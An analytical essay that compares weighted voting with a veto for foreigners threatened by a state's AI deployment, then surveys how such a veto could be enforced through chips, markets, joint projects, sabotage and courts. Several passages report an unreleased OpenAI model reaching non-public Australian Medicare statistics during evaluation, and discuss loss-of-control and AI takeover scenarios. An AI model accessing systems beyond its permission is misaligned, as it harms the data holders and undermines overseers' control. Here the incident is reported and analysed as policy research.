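Angell and Huseby object to building priority for the worse-off into the weights. One of their worries is that weights reflect how much people have at stake but not how they will vote. A poor voter might use his extra weight to elect a president whose policies make him poorer. He would then get even more weight at the next election and might use it to re-elect the same president. This could well happen in a general election, but the people of B are unlikely to vote for their own ruin by mistake.

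They also claim that, under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule, two equally well-off people would have equal stakes even if a decision affected one greatly and the other barely. This is wrong, because the weight depends on the difference between the options. With square-root weights, someone who would fall from 50 to 10 has 55 times the weight of someone who would fall from 50 to 49.

Their best objection is that people disagree about justice, and anyone who chooses *f* settles part of that disagreement before the vote. In A's case, the choice of *f* decides the outcome. The system passes under linear weights, fails narrowly under square-root weights, and fails by 32.2 to 15.7 under logarithmic weights, which give still more priority to the worse-off. A would argue for linear weights and B for logarithmic ones. Linear weights aren't neutral either, since they treat a point gained by someone at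 80 as making up for a point lost by someone at 20.

Someone also has to choose the floor for a veto, but A and B would have less to disagree about, because any floor above 10 and no higher than 50 gives B's people a veto.

### What each rule has to know

The system would win the square-root vote if the five billion people elsewhere each gained about 0.14 points instead of 0.10. Nobody could predict an AI system's effect on the average person's life to within 0.04 points on a scale of 100. The linear vote is nearly as sensitive, since the system would lose it if those people each gained less than 0.04 points. A small error in the estimated gain per person can change either result because it is multiplied by five billion.

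The outcome of the square-root vote also depends on the prediction for B. If B's people would fall to 15 instead of 10, the vote approves the system by 65.6 to 64.0. The veto's outcome stays the same unless the prediction is off by 20 points. Doubt about whether the harm will happen also weakens B's vote. If the fall to 10 has an 80 percent chance of happening and the gains are certain, B's expected weight drops from 78.2 to 62.5 and it loses. A veto also needs a minimum probability of harm, but an 80 percent chance of ruin would meet any sensible minimum.

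Turnout can change the result even if the weights are correct. With linear weights, the system loses if fewer than 40 percent of the people elsewhere vote, which could happen because they have only a tenth of a point at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that abstention can improve an equal vote, since a minority with a lot at stake may win when much of an indifferent majority stays at home. Weighted voting already reduces the influence of people with little at stake, so abstention would reduce it a second time and help B only by accident.

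Angell and Huseby concede that an official body might find the data for their weights very difficult to collect, and that collecting it might invade people's privacy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer a different objection, that anyone who knew the stakes would already know the best option and wouldn't need a vote. They reply that stakes measure how strongly a decision affects people but not which option they prefer. This is a good reply when, for example, a town knows that a new road matters a lot to a village but doesn't know whether the villagers want it. It is much weaker here, because anyone who can predict that B's people will fall from 50 to 10 also knows how they will vote. The people who calculate the stakes would in effect make the decision. If A's government supplied the figures, it could win the vote by slightly exaggerating the benefits to the rest of the world.

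A veto works less well when the predicted outcome is close to the floor. Suppose B's people started at 31 and would fall to 29. They could block the system over a loss of two points each, or 40 million points against 1,100 million. If they started at 50 and would fall to 31, they would lose 19 points each and have no veto. If the prediction were only "somewhere between 28 and 32", no one could tell whether B had a veto, so in that range a veto is as sensitive to error as a weighted vote.

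Sometimes nobody can tell who has the high stakes. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) constructs such a case, in which requiring unanimity produces more expected welfare than requiring any smaller majority. For example, in a group of ten, a project would give eight people a gain or a loss of 1 point, but each of the other two would either gain 20 or lose 400. If exactly one person objects, and each person is equally likely to be the objector, there is a one-in-five chance that she would lose 400. Going ahead would then lose the group an expected 37.6 points, so it is better to let her stop the project. The article also proves that a different anonymous rule would do even better. The example works only for small groups, since among five billion people somebody would always object.

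When a harm takes people far below the floor, as B's does, the veto is clearly more robust to error. A reviewing body would have to establish that B's people were likely to lose their livelihoods, but not how much anyone else would gain.

### What a voting rule can guarantee

In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024) ask how well a vote can do when voters only rank the options but officials know something about the voters' stakes. They judge a voting rule by its "distortion", the highest possible ratio of the best option's total welfare to the winner's. A distortion of 1 means the rule always picks the best option, while a distortion of 3 means the best option could produce up to three times as much welfare as the winner.

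Their opening example is a proposal to allow taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Suppose 10 percent of residents are renters who would each gain 100 points from the extra housing, and the other 90 percent are homeowners who would each gain 1 point from stopping it. For every 100 residents, passing the proposal is worth 1,000 points and defeating it is worth 90, but the homeowners defeat it if each resident has one vote. The ratio between these totals grows without limit as the renters' stakes rise, so no deterministic voting rule that lacks information about stakes can guarantee any minimum share of the best achievable total.

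Knowing the stakes makes it possible to limit the distortion. Flanigan and colleagues prove that if officials weight each vote by the voter's stake and choose the option with the most weighted first choices, the distortion is at most *m*, the number of options. They also prove that no rule without a lottery can guarantee a distortion below *m* − 1 if it has only one stakes figure for each voter. That figure can be the gap between the voter's best and worst options.

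An example with four options shows why. Three groups of equal size each rank their own plan first and the same compromise second, and each person would get 1 point from her own group's plan. The compromise might be worth 1 point to everyone or nothing to anyone, but the rankings and stakes are the same in both cases. Since choosing one group's plan may miss a compromise worth three times as much, and choosing the compromise may produce no welfare at all, the best the rule can guarantee is a distortion of 3. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule avoids this by measuring each person's stake separately for every pair of options, but ten options would require 45 figures per person.

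Rough estimates of voters' stakes still help. If officials overestimate some voters' stakes by up to a factor of δ, the distortion rises by at most that factor. Officials who overestimate some stakes threefold could still do much better than officials who ignore stakes altogether, at least by this measure.

However, what happens to B barely changes the measure. If A does nothing, the people in the case have 325,000 million points between them, and if it deploys the system, they have 325,300 million. The two totals differ by less than 0.1 percent, so either choice easily satisfies a guarantee that the best option is no more than twice as good as the winner. These results are a strong reason to consider stakes when the goal is total welfare, but they give no assurance that a small group will keep its vital interests.

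Flanigan and colleagues also consider what to do when nobody knows the stakes. They would give each voter a voting budget of 1 to spread over several elections, and a weight of *w* in one election would use *w*² of that budget. If people vote honestly and think their chance of swaying an election rises in proportion to the weight they put on it, they will spread their weight in proportion to their stakes.

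This would leave B badly outvoted. Suppose the vote on the AI system is held alongside another in which everyone has 10 points at stake. Each person in B would put a weight of 0.97 on the AI vote, each citizen of A 0.20 and each person elsewhere 0.01. The system would win by about 109 to 19. Someone in B has 20 times as much at stake as a citizen of A but only about five times the weight, because her budget is fixed however much she stands to lose. Flanigan and colleagues' guarantee weakens as voters' total stakes diverge, and they suggest choosing a set of elections that balances those totals. But it is hard to think of other decisions that would put as much at stake for everyone else as this one does for B.

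Blocking power can also reduce total welfare. *k-Approval Veto* studies rules that give each voter *k* approvals and *k* vetoes, and measures each voter's loss by her distance from the winner. With five options, raising *k* from 1 to 5 gives small groups much more protection from their worst options, but in the worst case the winner's total loss rises from 3 to 9 times the lowest possible total. Protecting a minority can therefore greatly increase total loss when the majority also has a good deal to lose.

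### A slower option

A might also be able to introduce the system slowly enough for B to find other trade. Suppose this would take A's citizens to 81 and the people elsewhere to 60.05, and leave B at 50. With linear weights, the slow option beats the fast one by 800 to 550 and beats doing nothing by 550 to 0. A weighted vote would choose the slow option if it were on the ballot.

Under weighted voting, A's government has no reason to put the slow version on the ballot. Its citizens prefer the fast version, which beats doing nothing by 1,100 to 800 when those are the only two choices. If B has a veto, the fast version can't pass, so the slow version is the best A can get and A has good reason to propose it. B could do equally well under weighted voting if it had the right to add options to the ballot.

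The slow option also shows why Brighouse and Fleurbaey insist on separate weights for each pair of options. B's people each have 40 points at stake between fast and slow, but nothing between slow and doing nothing. If they kept the same weight in both comparisons, they could decide a question that doesn't affect them.

### When another country needs the system

Now suppose the slow option isn't available and the system would also control a crop disease in country C. Without the system, C's 10 million people would fall from 50 to 10 instead of staying at 50. The table gives head counts in millions of people and weighted votes in millions of points, with the votes for deployment first.

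| Rule | B threatened | B and C both threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Equal vote for everyone with a stake | Approves, 5,300 to 20 | Approves, 5,310 to 20 |
| Linear weights | Approves, 1,100 to 800 | Approves, 1,500 to 800 |
| Square-root weights | Rejects, 65.6 to 78.2 | Approves, 104.7 to 78.2 |
| Logarithmic weights | Rejects, 15.7 to 32.2 | Rejects, 31.8 to 32.2 |
| Veto for B alone | Blocks | Blocks |
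| Equal vote among people whom either choice would put below 30 | Rejects, 0 to 20 | Rejects, 10 to 20 |

Everyone in B and C faces the same loss, so deploying the system would destroy the livelihoods of 20 million people to save those of 10 million. It still passes under square-root weights. Between B and C alone, B would win by 78.2 to 39.1, but the small gains in A and elsewhere add 65.6 to C's side. A concave function reduces the influence of such gains but doesn't exclude them, so enough of them can still outweigh the loss of a livelihood. The system fails under logarithmic weights, but so narrowly that raising the gain for people elsewhere from 0.10 to 0.105 would reverse the result.

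B's veto protects the larger group here only because B happens to be larger than C. If C had 200 million people, the veto would still block the system and ruin ten times as many people as it saved. Giving C a veto over doing nothing would leave A with no permissible option, a deadlock that someone would have to resolve. Weighted voting always produces an answer, and with 200 million people in C it would correctly approve the system by a huge margin.

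One possible compromise is a higher threshold for approval. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla 2026), a preprint, sets out a rule under which a decision needs the consent of people who hold at least a given share of the total stakes. At 100 percent, everyone with even a tiny stake has a veto. With linear weights and a threshold of two thirds, the system fails when only B is threatened, because its supporters hold 58 percent of the stakes. It also fails when C has 10 million people, at 65 percent, but passes when C has 200 million, at 92 percent. These results are sensible, but the second depends on the same tiny gains as before, and would change if the people elsewhere gained slightly more than 0.12 points each.

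An equal vote among the threatened people gives the same three results without counting those gains. It rejects the system by 20 million to 10 million, and would approve it by 200 million to 20 million if C were the larger country. The reviewing body would need to know only who would fall below the floor under each choice and how many there are.

This vote ignores how far people fall. Suppose B's people would drop to 29, just below the floor, while C's 10 million would die and drop to 0. An equal vote still rejects the system by 20 million to 10 million. If the threatened people's votes have linear weights, B has 20 × 21 = 420 million points and C has 10 × 50 = 500 million, so the system goes ahead, which seems right. The weights are also much safer to use within this group, because an error of 0.04 points per person would change B's total by less than 1 million points, while the same error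 for five billion people would change their total by 200 million.

Weighted voting therefore handles conflicts better than a veto, as long as only people with a vital interest at stake can vote. Until someone shows that blocking the system would put other people below the floor, B's veto is the safer rule, because it doesn't depend on adding up gains that nobody can measure. C's people would need a way to claim for themselves that blocking would put them below the floor, since neither A nor B can be trusted to make that claim accurately.

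## Whether foreigners could enforce a veto against a state with decisive AI

The comparison between a veto and a weighted vote assumed that State A would obey the result. If A had decisive AI, it could ignore either one. Foreigners could then stop A only if A still needed something from them, or if they had acted before its lead became decisive. Their chances also depend on what they want to stop.

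### Training, deployment, attack and refusal to share

State A could harm foreigners by training a dangerous system, by deploying it across the economy, by using it to attack or coerce them, or by refusing to share its benefits.

Training an AI system can be dangerous even if A never uses it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe AI systems that do AI research without human involvement and so improve faster than people can follow. They think a state that pursued this at full speed would probably lose control of the result, which would put everyone on earth above the significance threshold. They also recount that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. On the points scale used for the landfill, that is an expected loss of 0.003 points per person, below the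 threshold of 1 point. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials racing against a rival might accept a risk of 10 percent or more, an expected loss of at least 100 points per person.

A veto over deployment can come too late, because an AI model can affect another country before it is deployed. In June 2026 an unreleased AI model from the American company OpenAI got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI said this happened while it was evaluating the model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

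A ban suits attacks better than a veto does, because no country needs the option of consenting to being attacked. The UN Charter already forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Foreigners have no way to enforce that ban against a state stronger than all of them, and recasting the ban as a veto would not make it enforceable.

A veto also cannot make A share anything. If A found a cure for a deadly disease and kept it for its own citizens, people in country B could die even though A had done nothing they could block. At best, B could block something else A wanted and ask for the cure in return. B would have a claim to the cure itself only under a rule that required A to share it. One model is a 1971 treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*. Its preamble starts from the principle that satellite communication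 should be available to the world's nations without discrimination.

Even close allies have reason to want such a rule. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarizes evidence given to an Australian parliamentary committee that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions can affect the country's access to advanced models.

### Five kinds of leverage

To stop A, foreigners would need leverage, meaning some way to make ignoring them impossible or too costly. The table lists five possible sources.

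| Leverage | Who holds it | What it could stop | Once A has decisive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making inputs | A few companies and their governments | Training and large-scale deployment | Mostly gone, if A has enough chips or makes its own |
| Market access | Governments with large markets | Deployment in those markets | Weaker, because A needs fewer foreign customers |
| Votes in a joint project | Member states | Training and deployment by the project; the rules could also require sharing | Depends on A's willingness to obey |
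| Sabotage | States with capable spies, hackers or missiles | Training | Gone |
| A's courts and legislature | A's judges and lawmakers | Any of the four decisions | Could last, if A's government still obeys them |

### Chips and customers

Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, name two foreign companies that the United States can't currently replace. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that print their circuits. But this dependence could end if the United States built up its own industry or acquired enough chips.

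Suppose A needs 8 million chips to train its system, already owns 6 million and buys 250,000 a month. If its supplier stops selling now, A is 2 million short, but if the supplier waits eight months, A will have all the chips it needs. If A's engineers find a way to train the system with a quarter fewer chips, A already has enough. The supplier therefore has to act early, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

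The suppliers may not be free to refuse either. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced chip-making machines out of China since 2019. This helped the United States, the leading AI power, instead of restraining it, and China has still gone on building AI systems. The Netherlands would find it harder to refuse the United States, because ASML relies on American-made parts. Taiwan would find it harder still, since it relies on American weapons to deter an invasion.

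Governments can also deny a company access to customers in their territory. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict the model or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

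These powers could stop a sale in Paris, but they don't cover most of what foreigners have to fear. The EU's law exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, as well as systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. State A could therefore train a system at home and give it to its army without breaking the law. A private company that has to earn back the cost of training would care more about losing European customers than a government that paid for the system would. If A's AI could supply most of what its people wanted, A would hardly need foreign customers.

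A worldwide boycott would be harder to ignore, but each country would do better by letting others do the boycotting. In the hypothetical case, A's system makes goods slightly cheaper for five billion people outside A and B. To join a boycott, their governments would have to give up that gain to protect strangers.

### Votes in a joint project

The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964 to own and manage a global satellite communications system. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest it as a model for developing artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks. They use Intelsat to show how a joint project could work, without claiming that such a project is the right approach.

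Members had votes in proportion to their use of the system, which Intelsat first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members with 12.5 percent of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay a launch for 60 days, after which the United States could go ahead with the support of those three.

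In Intelsat, the United States had an absolute veto and the Europeans a suspensive one, both within a system of weighted votes. This shows that a powerful state may accept a weighted count if the count favours it. The American share even included long-distance calls within the United States. Weights based on use could easily defeat the purpose of weighting votes by stakes, because the people of B might lose their livelihoods to a system they hardly used.

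The United States had the money and technology to build the satellites alone. It wanted partners partly because a cooperative system serving developing countries would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. It also expected its technological lead to shrink, so it accepted less influence later in return for control at the start. From 1973 its share of the votes could not exceed 40 percent. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI grows. They also leave open whether anyone could enforce members' commitments once one member had a decisive advantage.

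A joint project is still the most promising way to get A to share, because its rules can require sharing. Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical information. However, MacAskill and Hadshar think a project with a few close allies and limited access for everyone else would be much more feasible. They want countries outside the project to receive some of the benefits, but those countries would have no vote to secure them.

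The partners would be safer if half of the project's chips were on their territory and they could switch them off. They could then stop A from using those chips, but not from copying the finished system and running it at home.

### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival powers to enforce something like a veto without any treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage would give states less reason to try.

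Rivals could start by spying on a state's AI project and secretly interfering with its training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it during that time. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state should expect to lose its project if any rival considers the risk unacceptable.

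Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect capable countries to threaten projects that they perceive as imminent dangers to their survival. Such threats would act as a veto without a reviewing body. Survival belongs on any list of vital interests, but each country would judge for itself whether it was in danger, and a rival that mistook a commercial data centre for a military project could start a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that rivals can tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. Inspectors could perform some of the functions of a reviewing body if the rivals trusted their findings.

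Sabotage is well suited to stopping training, but rivals have to use it before A's lead is decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "strategic monopoly" in which one state's AI overcomes even nuclear deterrence and leaves its rivals at its mercy. Since nobody could credibly threaten a state in that position, its rivals would have a reason to strike early, and it would have a reason to hide its progress. Satellite pictures of data centres might not reveal progress that came from better software instead of more chips.

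Small countries like B would be protected only as a side effect, if a rival stopped A's project to save itself. If A won the rival over by offering it a share in the system, B would have no threat of its own to make.

### Courts and lawmakers inside the state

A's own institutions might restrain it even when no foreign country could. Its legislature could refuse to pay for training, ban a dangerous use, or order the government to share a medicine. It could also give people abroad a suspensive veto under A's law by letting them sue when a project threatened their subsistence and requiring work to stop until the court ruled.

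Foreigners would start from a weak position in the United States, where the Supreme Court in 2020 treated it as settled that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. Congress could give them rights by law, but a later Congress could repeal that law, and foreigners could not vote for either Congress. In the invented case, each citizen of A gains 2 points if A deploys its system, so A's voters might well support a repeal.

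Domestic limits on A's government would also have to hold once it had decisive AI. Governments need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, some of whom may refuse an illegal order. If AI could do their work, the government would need their cooperation less. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Foreigners therefore have a stake in whether A's citizens can still control their government, even though they can do little to help.

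### Withholding an input or counting votes

The main argument that a veto is more workable than weighted voting runs as follows:

1. A state with decisive AI will ignore any rule it dislikes unless someone can make it comply.
2. A weighted vote constrains the state only if it accepts the count.
3. A country that controls something the state needs can block it by withholding that thing, whether or not the state agrees.
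4. Therefore, foreigners can enforce a veto more easily than a weighted vote.

The argument works for a country that controls an input that A still needs. The Dutch government could refuse an export licence without first calculating how much five billion people stood to gain from A's system.

However, the same government could refuse the licence until A obeyed a weighted vote, so this leverage could enforce either rule. The veto has the advantage of leaving less to argue about. A could always dispute a close weighted vote, and a supplier that wanted to keep selling could pretend to agree with A, but it would be much harder for them to deny that 20 million people were about to lose their livelihoods.

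The more serious problem is that few countries hold such inputs, and those countries are often not the ones with the most at stake. Taiwan and the Netherlands together have about 41 million people, half a percent of humanity. At most, the argument shows that their governments could block A. The people of B could not, because they depend on their trade with A and A gains nothing from it.

If state A has decisive AI, a poorer state B might persuade one of A's suppliers to act for it. A contract for chip-making machines could suspend deliveries whenever an independent reviewing body found that A's plans threatened a vital interest abroad. But the supplier would have to want that clause. Suppose it sells A €30 billion of equipment a year, and B's 20 million people earn an average of €2,000 each. Making up for the lost sales would take three-quarters of B's total income of €40 billion, which B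 could not afford.

A could also pay the supplier to drop the clause, so the power to waive it should belong to B's people. Suppliers would probably accept these terms only if they feared A's system or their voters cared enough about people in B. Either is possible, but B's protection would then depend on somebody else's fears or generosity.

### Does leverage make a veto legitimate?

Being able to block A doesn't give a country the right to do so. The political theorist Terry Macdonald offers a "realist" reading of the all-affected principle, which takes existing power more seriously than most accounts do. She thinks democrats should start with the institutions that already govern people's lives, including companies, markets and informal networks, instead of designing an ideal electorate. For her, an institution is legitimate if it deserves the support of people in their actual circumstances.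 It earns that support by helping the people it affects act together to pursue their interests.

Macdonald also thinks people can exercise political agency not only by voting but by dragging their feet, evading a rule or moving their money elsewhere. A boycott of A's products, or a refusal by researchers to work on its system, could therefore be part of democratic politics even without a vote.

But for Macdonald, how useful a kind of power is for democracy depends on whether a group can use it, through an institution, to advance interests its members share. If the Dutch government withheld machines from A to win lower tariffs, that would not help the people A threatened. The refusal would have a better claim to legitimacy if people in B could ask for it, present their evidence and decide when to end it.

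Macdonald argues that joining the body that harms them doesn't always help affected people. A company that pollutes a community may consult the residents without changing much, because it isn't equipped to serve their interests. The residents may do better to join outsiders who share their concerns and can put pressure on the company. This suggests that B would gain more from an alliance with chip suppliers and other threatened countries than from a few seats on the board of A's AI project. It also counts against giving B a weighted vote alongside people who mostly want the system. A veto has less of this problem, because B can use it without persuading anyone.

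Macdonald's test forbids excluding affected people from an institution only if that institution has a substantial capacity to advance their interests. This has an awkward result when no alliance is available. The more single-mindedly A's project served A, the less the people of B would gain by joining it, and the weaker their democratic claim to be included would become. Macdonald accepts that her principle can leave injustices in place and treats justice as a separate question. B could still object that A has no right to ruin it, and that objection seems a better basis for B's veto than Macdonald's account of legitimacy, which is more useful for deciding how to organise the leverage.

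### What foreigners have now

No international body has a general power to stop a country's AI project, and foreigners often get no warning. For example, OpenAI's model reached Australia's Medicare statistics on 18 June 2026. The company learnt of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered.

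The breach did not threaten a vital interest. OpenAI said its model had accessed no personal health records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. But a country can't object to something it doesn't know about. Spain at least had a right to be told about France's dam before construction began.

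Australia's parliament set up a committee on AI on 20 August, according to Webb, Newcomb and colleagues' *From patchwork to playbook* (2026). In October the committee urged the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

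CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that on 10 November the government announced that AI companies would have to report immediately when their models went rogue and open them to evaluation. A new regulator would be able to impose penalties. OpenAI is unlikely to face any for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that OpenAI's agent had broken no current law, and that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

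The committee's final report, with 46 recommendations, was out by early December, but it doesn't change the law by itself. The government plans to introduce a bill in parliament in 2027, according to *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

These measures would give Australia earlier warnings and some power over companies that operate there, but would not let it stop a training run in California. The proposed condition on early access covers only models that companies train in Australia. According to Piper Alderman, the committee suggested that companies training elsewhere could meet its independent evaluation requirements through a network of AI safety institutes. Australia also wants American AI companies to invest in the country, and threatening to shut them out could put that investment at risk. Albanese has called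 for global standards too, according to The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026).

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November. The channel might let one side explain an accident quickly enough to keep the other from sabotaging its project by mistake. But the arrangement gives neither side a veto, and it leaves out about 190 other countries.

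Those countries do have a place in the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss AI, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence. Neither can order a state to stop anything, and both cover only non-military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The panel could still give a future reviewing body independent estimates of the danger.

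### Public buy-in as a claim to consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. They wanted the ban to stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and there was "strong public buy-in".

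The demand for buy-in amounts to a claim to consent, because the public could keep the ban in place even if every expert thought the technology was safe. The demand also covers development, when foreigners have the most leverage. Because the default would be a ban, people who had never heard of a project wouldn't have to organise against it.

Someone would still have to enforce the ban. Several months before the statement, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the same capabilities that make AI dangerous. Even a treaty would be ineffective without verification, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A binding ban with inspections would partly answer this objection, but a state that expected to win the race might refuse to sign.

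Measuring buy-in would be difficult too. The Straits Times reported that in an August 2026 survey by JWS Research, 44 percent of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17 percent saw it as an opportunity, and the rest were conflicted or unsure. That isn't strong support, but it isn't a refusal of any particular project either. A would have to disclose its plans before anyone could give informed consent to them.

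The statement also doesn't specify which public has to agree. If only A's citizens count, people who expect to gain from the system could consent to risks for everyone else. A worldwide vote would include foreigners, but B's 20 million people are only 0.25% of humanity, so they would make almost no difference even if they all voted no. Requiring a majority in every country would give each of about 195 publics a veto, and at least one would probably use it.

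Requiring consent from the people whose vital interests the project threatened would protect B without giving every country a veto over every system. But if training might kill everyone, all of humanity would have to be asked, and B would again be part of the worldwide vote.
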